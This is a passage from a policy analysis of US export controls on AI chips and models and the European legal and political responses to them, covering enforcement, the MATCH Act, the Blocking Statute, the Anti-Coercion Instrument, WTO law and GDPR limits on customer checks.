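Fokker Services, a Dutch aircraft maintenance company, shows how the United States can enforce its rules against a business beyond the reach of American police. Between 2005 and 2010, the company carried out more than 1,100 transactions that broke US rules, most of them supplying parts or repairs to customers in Iran, and earned about $21 million in revenue. Employees hid the customers' identities from American suppliers.

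Fokker Services reported itself to the US Treasury and Commerce departments in 2010. In a 2014 settlement, it agreed to pay $21 million, cooperate with investigators and improve its controls, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if it kept its promises. A federal judge refused to approve the deal because he thought it too lenient, but an appeals court overruled him in 2016. The company probably had little choice but to cooperate, since most Western aircraft contain American parts. A European cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips would be in much the same position.

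### Finding out where the chips went

BIS can impose these penalties only if it learns of the violation. It has about a dozen export control officers at American embassies and consulates, including in Frankfurt and Helsinki, who visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. The officers need the host government's consent. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes purchases harder. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List. A company that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to ask its government to allow the visit.

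Inspection visits can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already shipped the real servers to China, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the building's law firm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues more broadly that chip controls assume end users and end uses can be verified but do not themselves provide a way to verify them.

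Congress may soon require better proof that chips sold abroad have not been smuggled. The Chip Security Act, which is in both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to start demanding this proof. Exporters could provide it through audits or location checks.

One kind of location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Frankfurt gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to make a round trip. A chip in Beijing would need at least 78 milliseconds. A smuggler can easily add delay, but that makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler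 needs a faster connection than the inspectors allowed for, or control of one of their servers.

Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. That would be cheap for an agency whose requested budget for 2027 is $450 million, and chip makers would probably bear the cost anyway.

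The checks would also weaken Europe's position, because Nvidia could run them over the internet without asking the German government to admit anyone. They would not help much with the remote-access rule, though, because a chip in Marseille would pass every location test even if a company from Shenzhen were using it remotely. To detect such use, BIS would need to know how much computing power the operator supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing cloud providers to find out, but they rate these audits as relatively invasive and only moderately effective. To read a French company's customer records, an American auditor would also need the kind of cooperation that location checks do not require.

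### Who has authority over a chip in Frankfurt?

International law treats the power to make rules differently from the power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that no country may exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but it left countries much more freedom to make rules about events abroad. Today a government usually needs a recognised connection with the conduct it regulates, such as where the conduct takes place, the nationality of those involved, a substantial effect at home or a threat to national security.

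US agencies summarise Washington's position for foreign companies as "the law follows the goods", a phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote. The argument is strongest where the buyer accepted the conditions. A German company that buys servers after being told about the resale rules should expect BIS to apply them. The United States also has a plausible national security interest, because a resale in Europe can defeat a control on exports to China.

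European governments reply that they regulate what people do in Europe. In 1982 the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, so a country cannot claim authority over foreigners just because of what they hold. That objection is strongest against the foreign direct product rule, which can make a chip subject to the EAR even if it has no American parts. If one German company sells such a chip to another in Hamburg, the United States has no connection with the buyer, the seller or the place.

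The Europeans have the better legal argument about such a sale, but it may not help them much. BIS rarely has to enforce anything in Hamburg, because it can stop the next shipment at an American port or order American companies not to supply the violator. A government may normally decide what leaves its own territory, and that power is enough to punish most violations.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

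European governments once defeated a US export control of this kind. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to sell Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent European companies that made equipment under American licences. Some of these companies had signed their contracts before the ban.

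Britain used a law against foreign trade restrictions to forbid four companies from complying with the US rules. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, to deliver its compressors. Three compressors left Le Havre by ship on 26 August, and the Commerce Department issued a denial order against Dresser France the same day. It later issued similar orders against British, Italian and German companies, though it soon limited the orders to oil and gas equipment.

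The dispute also reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, whose parent company was in Houston, refused to deliver geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) because they were meant for the Soviet Union. Its French customer sued. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered delivery, holding that Sensor was a Dutch company and that international law gave the US no authority over the sale.

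Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He announced that the allies had agreed on a common economic strategy towards the Soviet Union, but the French government promptly said it was not a party to any such agreement.

The allies had several advantages in 1982. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, opposed him, and Washington wanted European help with a wider policy towards Moscow, including new American missiles in Europe. Perhaps most importantly, the compressors were already in French factories and dockyards, where a French minister could order them loaded onto a ship. The French government could give a similar order today to a company with H100s in Marseille, but it cannot order the next generation of chips out of a warehouse in Taiwan or make Anthropic provide access to models running on a server in Virginia.

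### The MATCH Act and ASML

The MATCH Act, the bill that worries European governments most, would revive the same dispute over chipmaking machines. Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that on 8 December 2026 the House and Senate both included it in their drafts of the defence bill. The act would give allied countries 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment going to China, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Anyone servicing such equipment in Chinese chip factories would also need a licence, unless a non-Chinese company owns the factory. The rules would expire after five years.

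An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), shows in detail how such a law could work. It gave allies 240 days to adopt the controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to that country's equipment. It could claim jurisdiction over a machine that had any American content, or that contained a chip presumed to come from American technology. BIS would then send is-informed letters, the kind Lutnick sent to Anthropic, to the chief executives of the companies concerned, setting out the penalties.

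That version would also have let US agencies judge how allied officials applied their own export controls. The agencies could have ended the American controls once a country had adopted its own, but would have had to restore them within 60 days of deciding that the country had materially weakened its controls, including through its licensing practices. The American rules could therefore have returned if Dutch officials approved too many exports.

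Dutch rules already stop ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China, and the MATCH Act targets older ones. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. It also cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the Act threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China. That is 15% to 21% of the 2025 total. Morningstar adds that ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is so strong, so one Dutch lawmaker's description of the bill as "disastrous" for the company looks exaggerated. The servicing business would be harder to replace, since the machines it depends on are already in China.

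The bill's American supporters have a reasonable complaint about fairness. If an American toolmaker must turn down a Chinese customer who can then buy from a Dutch or Japanese competitor, the American company loses a sale and the United States may gain nothing. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, says the bill would level the playing field. In the past, Washington adopted strict controls first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

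The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answered on 30 November 2026 after a meeting of trade ministers. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He also offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Germany has its own stake because ASML relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf.

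Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) reports that he also called the EU's own controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage". This does not fully answer the American objection, because even if no machine leaves Europe in breach of European rules, those rules allow sales and servicing that Congress wants to stop. His point about who should decide is stronger. The Dutch government may have good reasons for permitting a sale, but the MATCH Act would give it 150 days to change its position before the United States made the decision for it.

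Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to enforce the Act if it passed, and notes that Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Beijing. That discretion may protect ASML for a while, but it also means the company could lose a large market whenever a president's view of China changed. Reiners adds that China might retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese factories. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths, a response to American measures, also hurt European companies.

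### The Blocking Statute

Regulation 2271/96, known as the Blocking Statute, forbids European companies to comply with a list of foreign laws. The EU adopted it in 1996 against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies to companies incorporated in the EU, including the subsidiaries of American ones. If a listed law harms a company's interests, the company must tell the Commission within 30 days. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law, and a company that loses money because of such a law can sue whoever caused the loss.

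The EU Blocking Statute protects companies only against the laws listed in its annex, which contains only American measures on Cuba and Iran, not the EAR. A French operator that turns away a customer because BIS requires a licence therefore does not breach the statute, and the customer cannot use it to demand service.

Adding a law to the annex would be fairly easy. The Commission adopts a delegated act naming the law, and the act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. In 2018 the Commission added several American laws on Iran this way in response to Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement. It adopted the act on 6 June, and the new annex applied from 7 August. To be listed, a foreign law must apply outside its own country and harm the interests of the Union and its people or companies. Listing the whole of the EAR would be reckless, because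 it would forbid Europeans to obey American controls on missile parts, so the Commission would have to name particular provisions, such as section 744.24.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (C-124/20), decided in December 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what happens to a company when two governments give it opposite orders. Telekom Deutschland provided telephone and internet services to the German branch of an Iranian state bank. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, and Telekom cancelled the contracts within days without giving a reason. Its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

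The court held that the Blocking Statute applies even if no American official has told the company to do anything, so obeying a listed law out of caution is still a breach. A company can end a contract without giving a reason if national law allows that, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. A national court can declare the cancellation void.

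But the judges held that before a national court reinstates the contract, it must check that the result would not be disproportionate, weighing the aims of the Statute against the losses the company would probably suffer. The court should also consider whether the company had applied to the Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not done. Exemptions are available if refusing to comply would seriously damage the company or the Union.

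For a cloud company, losing access to future chips could well count as serious damage. If the Commission listed section 744.24, a French operator with 4,000 H100s might ask for an exemption, arguing that serving one Chinese-owned customer could put the operator on the Entity List. If the Commission agreed, the Statute would change little. If it refused, the operator would have to choose which government to disobey. Germany's maximum fine for breaching the Statute is €500,000, while BIS could stop the operator from replacing its machines.

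American courts offer little relief. In 2001 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to let defendants in a Cuba trade case rely on Canadian, British and European blocking laws. Total left Iran in August 2018, the month the longer annex took effect, which suggests that companies already understood how little relief American courts would offer.

The Blocking Statute could be more useful against a small supplier or a subsidiary with its own equipment in Europe. But it cannot keep a model running if the weights are in the United States. A court could order a developer's Irish subsidiary to perform a contract, but the American parent would still control the service, and the Statute does not apply to the parent.

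### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation (EU) 2023/2675, lets the EU retaliate against a foreign government that coerces it or a member state. A country engages in coercion when it interferes with their legitimate sovereign choices by applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make them adopt, change or drop a particular act. The EU must consider how severe the pressure is, whether it forms part of a pattern, whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern, and whether that country tried in good faith to negotiate.

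Most US rules on frontier compute do not fit this definition of coercion, even if they are harmful, unfair or perhaps unlawful. Lutnick's order of June 2026 hurt European users, but he was not trying to make any European government do anything. BIS wants the remote-access rule to keep computing power from Chinese companies, whatever the policy of the country where the data centre is.

The MATCH Act fits much better. It specifies which export rules a government must adopt, sets a deadline and threatens the country's companies if the government refuses. The United States would argue that Chinese military use of advanced chips is a recognised concern and that Congress wants diplomacy first. The House committee's version did instruct officials to start negotiating immediately, but it allowed no result except controls with the same practical effect as the American ones, so the EU would have a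 good counterargument.

The Commission first investigates, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, to confirm this by qualified majority (15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the population). The Council has eight to ten weeks to decide. The EU then tries to persuade the other country to stop. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, and the member states vote on them in a committee. This stage should normally take no longer than six months. If every stage uses its full time, the process lasts about a year, far longer than the 18 days that Lutnick's controls on Anthropic's models lasted.

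The EU's possible countermeasures go well beyond tariffs. It can restrict exports, imports, services and investment, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, limit their intellectual property rights or keep them out of European research programmes. It could, for example, stop public authorities from signing new contracts with American cloud companies.

The Council vote is a large obstacle. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper by Lukas Schaupp, argues that political hesitation blocks the instrument before any countermeasure is even considered. It proposes that the Commission alone decide whether coercion has occurred and that the member states decide how to respond. That could save a couple of months and spare governments an awkward vote. But they would still have to vote on the countermeasures, and a government afraid to say it has been coerced is unlikely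 to be more willing to retaliate.

This hesitation was visible in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries because they opposed his plans for Greenland. The threat was clearly coercive, and the French president wanted the EU to prepare the instrument. The EU had not triggered it when Trump dropped the threat a few days later. Talk of retaliation may have helped, as may falling share prices and resistance in Congress. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) concludes that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the real constraint is political.

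France and Germany nevertheless want a faster response to the use of trade as a weapon. Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026) describes their joint proposal for one. The Commission is also seeking powers to retaliate rapidly, according to The Irish Times' *Get tough and 'promiscuous'* (2026). Its plan is mainly about dependence on China, but a quick procedure would be more useful against an American cut-off, which can take effect the day it is announced.

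### World trade law

A complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) would start with the rule that generally forbids members to restrict exports through bans or licences. A US control on chips or machine parts going to the Netherlands could breach this rule. It applies less clearly to ASML's case, because the United States would be restricting Dutch exports to China, and the WTO's founders wrote the rule with each country's own exports in mind. The rule doesn't cover remote use of a model, which is a service and comes under a separate agreement.

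The United States would invoke the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The exception lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as during an emergency in international relations or when the trade supplies a military establishment. Washington has long argued that only the country taking the action can judge whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs.

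The chip controls would be easier to defend than the steel tariffs, because advanced chips have obvious military uses. A worldwide ban that includes France and Canada would be harder to justify than one aimed at China. But even if Europe won, the ruling might have little effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

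Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to impose trade countermeasures if it wins before a panel and the other side blocks the case with such an appeal. Getting that far would probably take years. European governments may also hesitate to argue that the security exception is narrow, since they need it for their own export controls and for sanctions on Russia.

### Acting against your own supplier

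The EU's most obvious means of pressure is its market. By Synergy's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about €43 billion from European cloud customers in 2024. Restricting their business would affect them, but it would also affect the hospitals and ministries that use their services, which can't all move to European providers within a year. In August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, and it can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere only if it has another supplier.

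ASML gives Europe stronger leverage over the United States. If the Dutch government withheld ASML's machines or spare parts, American chip companies would suffer badly, and so would Europeans waiting for those companies' chips. The machines also depend on American technology, including light sources that ASML builds in San Diego. According to ChinaTalk, Washington could in theory cut ASML off from American technology, fine it or even seize its assets if it defied the extended US rules. Stopping all shipments would therefore be an act of desperation, but the possibility gives the Dutch more influence in negotiations than most allies have.

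Security concerns make retaliation even riskier. Italo Colantone, an economist at Bocconi University, points out in *Trade and Economic Coercion* (IEP@BU, 2026) that Europe depends on the United States for its defence and that Europe's main asset is its market power. Governments near Russia may think that access to Fable is not worth a dispute with the country that keeps troops on their territory, and they could vote against retaliation in the Council.

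The Anti-Coercion Instrument is still the best of the formal tools if the EU uses it against something like the MATCH Act. In that case the American demand is specific, the deadline leaves time to respond, and several large member states already support the Dutch. The EU could open an investigation and prepare limits on public contracts without imposing them. That might persuade the White House to use its discretion, or at least make Congress consider what the law could cost American companies. Threatening to limit contracts would be more credible than threatening to stop buying chips, because European authorities could award some new contracts to other providers without switching off anything they already use.

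A government could repeat what France did in 1982 and order an operator of chips already in Europe to keep serving its customers. The chips would run, but the operator would risk a denial order and would need to know who would pay for its losses and supply its next machines. If the government could not answer that, the operator would probably ask it not to give the order. No comparable order could restore a model hosted in the United States, so the threat of retaliation would have to work before the developer switched it off.

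## Would checking customers' identity and nationality break EU law?

A provider can usually check where a business customer has its headquarters and who owns it without breaking EU law, as long as it collects no more data than it needs. Checking nationality is much riskier. A provider that refused to serve people living in Europe because of their nationality, with only a US order to justify it, would probably break an EU regulation and some national laws. Sending customers' personal details to US officials is also hard to do lawfully outside a criminal investigation.

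The main EU law on customer checks is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable living people. Companies have no rights under it, so most of what BIS wants to know under the remote-access rule, such as a customer's headquarters, its parent and the number of chips it rents, falls outside the GDPR. The GDPR applies when a provider checks the people behind the company, including its shareholders and the employee who opened the account. If a data-centre operator in Marseille keeps shareholders' details, the GDPR protects a shareholder in Hangzhou as well as one in Lyon.

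### What American rules make providers ask

The fullest US list of customer checks comes from a proposal that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made US cloud companies verify every foreign customer, mainly so that investigators could trace hackers who rent American servers and move on. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces the text. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it.

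The provider would collect everyone else's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the places where they would use the service. It would also record the IP address, date and time of each login. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same, so a small firm in Lille that resells Amazon's servers would need its own written programme. The provider would have to ask a Belgian customer whether she was a US person, but not what her nationality was.

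AGORA lists the rule as proposed, and BIS does not seem to have finalised it since. The identity checks rest on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, but the duty to report large AI training runs by foreigners lost its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order.

Similar checks have returned as conditions for individual chip sales. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration has applied many of the abandoned Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer requirements case by case. The January 2026 rule on chips for China and Macau requires applicants to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and a list of certain remote users. Cloud customers using those chips may not share model weights with anyone the applicant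 has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will confirm the applicant's statements using "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule does not require disclosure of anyone's nationality.

Avellar and Grunewald would go further for high-risk chip buyers. They suggest collecting the names of top executives, directors and significant shareholders, along with the intended use, and uploading this information to a BIS website.

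| Data | American rule or proposal that calls for it | Main difficulty in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and parent company | Remote-access rule; January 2026 chip-licensing rule | Little under the GDPR, since this is company data |
| Names of owners and directors | 2024 proposal, for owners; Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, for both | Needs a legal basis and must be limited to the people who matter |
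| Nationality | June 2026 directive | Rarely necessary; risk of unlawful discrimination |
| Places of use and login records | 2024 proposal | Long storage of records about individuals |
| Purpose and usage | Remote-access rule, for recommender systems | Provider may not read customers' personal data on US orders |

### What Anthropic's new policy covers

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June 2026, four days before Lutnick's letter, according to ConductAtlas, which compares successive versions of companies' terms. The changed passages mention age and identity but not citizenship. HSF Kramer linked the change to the June shutdown, saying that the company may now collect citizenship and nationality "presumably in an effort to comply with the directive", but the policy's wording does not support this. An Anthropic engineer also denied any connection with the two models, according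 to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

Anthropic may still learn many customers' nationality by accident. When it asks for verification, it can collect an image of an identity document, the information printed on it, a photo or video of the customer and a template of their facial geometry. A passport states its holder's nationality, but an American driving licence usually doesn't, and foreigners can get one, so the checks would be a poor way to separate Americans from everyone else. These changes to the privacy policy apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Businesses may also have to provide their registration number and a photo ID of the person acting for them, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images.

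Whether Anthropic could start sorting customers by nationality after another letter like Lutnick's depends partly on whether European law would let it ask.

### A US order is not a "legal obligation"

Anyone who handles personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The obvious candidate, Article 6(1)(c), allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but only if EU law or the law of a member state lays down that obligation (Article 6(3)). An American regulation therefore does not qualify, however severe the penalty for ignoring it.

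In 2006, the EU's data-protection authorities decided that a duty under foreign law does not by itself justify recording personal data in Europe. After the Enron scandal, Congress had required companies listed in the United States to set up hotlines for reporting accounting fraud, and their European subsidiaries wanted to rely on that duty to record accusations against employees. The authorities refused, reasoning that foreign governments could otherwise get round European rules by passing laws of their own. They did accept that a company might have a legitimate interest in running a hotline, provided it protected the people whose data it recorded.

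Legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, is also the best basis for export checks. The provider must have a lawful interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. An operator in Marseille that wants to keep buying American chips has such an interest. If the Commission added the remote-access rule to the Blocking Statute, obeying that rule would become illegal in the EU, and the interest would be hard to call lawful.

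The Court of Justice of the European Union restricted this basis in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), holding that a private company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime, because that is unrelated to its business. An operator that checks ownership to decide whether it may sign a contract is in a stronger position, because selling computing power is its business. Storing everyone's login records for years in case BIS asks for them looks much closer to what the Court rejected.

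The other legal bases are weaker. Consent must be free, and a hospital employee who would lose her tools by refusing has not consented freely. A contract justifies using only the data indispensable for performing it, such as payment details, and only the data of the person who signed it. Providers do have a legal obligation under EU law when the EU's own sanctions forbid them to supply someone, so they have a stronger legal basis for screening customers against EU sanctions lists.

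The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the GDPR little attention in 2024. When companies raised it, the agency replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by "relevant exemptions", which it did not name. The GDPR plainly protects a person's name and home address, and the Court of Justice held in 2016 that even a dynamic IP address can be personal data. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), by contrast, warns that the GDPR may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data BIS requires. That warning is too broad, because much ownership data concerns companies rather than people, but it may be right about some individual shareholders.

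### How much a provider may ask for

Even with a legal basis, a provider may collect only what it needs for its purpose. In *Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025), the Court of Justice considered a French railway company's requirement that customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets. The court held that the company did not need this information to sell a ticket, and that customers' rights could outweigh its interest in addressing them politely, particularly because of the risk of discrimination. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company will struggle to justify asking every user for a passport.

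The remote-access rule depends on where companies have their headquarters, so it gives an operator no reason to collect nationality. A customer who rents eight H100s is far below the limit of about 760, so it does not need to supply its owners' birth dates either. The operator may still want to know whether a small customer has a Chinese parent company, in case BIS adds all covered customers' chips together, but it can find out by asking one question about the company.

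American law, by contrast, pushes providers to collect more information about their customers. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the suspended Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability for dealing with companies that are at least 50% owned by listed entities. A supplier that made an honest mistake about a shareholder would still be liable, so its lawyers will want to collect everything they can. Parker Poe adds that the rule would make cloud and software sellers trace the ownership of customers that are affiliates of listed companies, even for routine products, and that no commercial screening tool can yet add up holdings across the American lists.

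Finding out who owns a customer is harder than it used to be. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Newer EU law gives access to people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, but it is doubtful whether checking compliance with the EAR qualifies, so an operator will often have to ask the customer who its owners are.

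The GDPR also limits how a provider may use customers' answers. It may not use data collected for ownership checks in its marketing. Billing records may show how many chips a customer used, but the provider would need a separate justification to reuse them to profile individual employees.

A cloud company has even less freedom with the personal data its customers store and process on its machines. It normally handles this data as a "processor", which under Article 28 of the GDPR may act only on the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A requirement under US law does not count here either. So an operator that wants to rely on the exception for recommender systems should not open a Chinese-owned shop's customer files to check what the chips are used for. It can ask the shop for a written declaration, measure how heavily the chips are used, or have the shop show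 its set-up to an auditor.

Storage times would have been a problem for the 2024 proposal. Providers would have had to keep their records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. If a customer kept an account for ten years, the record of her first login would be stored for at least twelve, and a European regulator would ask why anyone needed it for that long.

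### When does nationality become sensitive?

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including racial or ethnic origin. A provider may use such data only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. Nationality is not one of these kinds, and a French passport reveals little about its holder's ethnic origin.

Nationality can become sensitive in combination with other facts. The Court of Justice held in August 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact receive the same protection as the fact itself. In that case, a Lithuanian official's published declaration named his partner and so indirectly revealed his sexual orientation. A provider that combined nationality with birthplace, surname and a photograph to guess which Germans had Chinese ancestry would be processing data about ethnic origin. It would have no good ground for doing so, and it would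 learn nothing that BIS needs, since the EAR use citizenship and permanent residence rather than ancestry.

Asking customers for a selfie may cause more legal trouble than asking for a passport. The GDPR's special categories of data include biometric data used to identify someone, such as a template of facial geometry that software compares with a passport photo. ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic relies on consent when customers "choose" to verify themselves this way. That choice is real only if customers who decline can keep the service by verifying themselves another way, perhaps through a video call or an electronic identity card.

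### Sending the file to Washington

A provider that may lawfully hold a customer's details does not automatically have the right to send them to BIS. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a non-EU court or authority requiring a company to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. The company may still find another ground for the transfer in the Regulation.

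The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national data protection authorities, published its final guidelines on Article 48 of the GDPR in June 2025. The guidelines set a two-step test: the company needs a legal basis under Article 6, as for any other use of the data, and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V. An international agreement can supply both.

The EU and the United States have such an agreement for criminal cases. It lets prosecutors ask a European government for evidence, and it extends to administrative bodies like BIS when they expect their investigation to lead to a prosecution. The Justice Department could use it to investigate a server smuggler in Munich. It would not cover a routine licence application or a monthly list of customers.

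Without an agreement, the company must look to Article 49, which allows transfers in exceptional situations. Four of its grounds might seem to help:

- Explicit consent could work for a director who wants her company to get the licence and understands the risks. It is no use for hundreds of employees.
- Important reasons of public interest count only if EU or national law recognises the interest. The Board says it is not enough that the foreign authority pursues an aim, such as fighting terrorism, that Europeans share in the abstract. American security therefore doesn't qualify merely because the EU has export controls of its own.
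- Legal claims can justify a transfer when BIS is already investigating the operator and the operator needs the data to defend itself. The mere possibility of a case some day is not enough.
- A compelling legitimate interest can justify a transfer that does not recur and concerns few people, but the operator must tell its data-protection authority and the people concerned.

These grounds would allow occasionally sending a file about a few named individuals, but not the ongoing transfer of customer records to a government website that Avellar and Grunewald have in mind, unless the records covered only companies.

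The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

A large American company can often avoid the direct transfer because its parent in California already holds the data. The Board's guidelines discuss a parent that receives an order from its own government and then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary still has to satisfy Chapter V before it sends anything. But once the parent lawfully holds the data, BIS can send its request to the parent. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic's policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to comply with "applicable law" or an enforceable government request.

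### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe appeal

Most everyday transfers from European subsidiaries to American parents rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. In July 2023 the Commission decided that American companies protect data adequately if they certify that they follow the Framework's principles, so European businesses can send them data without further formalities. BIS cannot certify because it is not a company, so the Framework never justifies sending a customer file directly to the agency. The Framework's principles also let certified companies make exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

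Philippe Latombe, the French politician who called the June shutdown a kill switch, asked the EU courts in 2023 to annul the Framework. He argued that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It assessed American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision, so it did not consider that in January 2025 Trump fired three members of the privacy oversight board that helps supervise the Framework.

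Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (C-703/25 P). The appeal still appears to be pending, and the Framework remains valid unless the Court annuls it. The Court annulled both of its predecessors, in 2015 and 2020.

If Latombe won, companies would fall back on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved and Anthropic's policy already names as an alternative. They would have to assess for themselves whether US surveillance law undermines the clauses, using much the same facts that had persuaded the judges. The judgment would affect a provider less if it kept identity checks inside the EU.

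### Access to data and access to computing power

European debates about American clouds often conflate export controls with the CLOUD Act of 2018. The Act lets US investigators, with the right warrant or other legal process, make a provider under US jurisdiction produce customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The export controls in the EAR govern whether the customer may have the machine or the model at all.

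The usual protections against American data requests therefore do not protect against export controls. A French hospital that encrypts its files and keeps the only key makes a CLOUD Act warrant nearly useless, but it can still lose its account in an afternoon. If the hospital moves to a "sovereign" cloud run by a French provider with no American business, the CLOUD Act will probably not reach its files at all. But the provider's Nvidia chips remain subject to the EAR, so it may still need BIS's permission to serve certain customers.

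BIS can issue its own subpoenas, and many of the records it would ask for contain nothing about individuals. Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the Union where that access would conflict with EU or national law. The conflict might concern trade secrets, for instance, because a competitor could learn a lot from a record showing that a carmaker has rented 2,000 chips.

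As under the GDPR, an international agreement makes the foreign order enforceable. Without one, if obeying the order would put the provider in conflict with European law, it may hand over the data only if three conditions hold. The foreign legal system must require the order to be specific, reasoned and shown to be proportionate. A court there must be able to review the provider's objection. That court must also be able to consider European legal interests in the data. The provider may then release only the minimum, and must normally tell the customer first.

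An export-control directive like Lutnick's is unlikely to meet these conditions, since he gave few reasons and Congress has largely exempted such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A BIS subpoena is more likely to meet them, because the agency needs a federal judge to enforce it and the provider can object in court. In either case, Article 32 wouldn't restore a customer's computing power, because it restricts what the provider may disclose, and a provider can cut off a customer without disclosing anything.

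### Refusing a customer because of a passport

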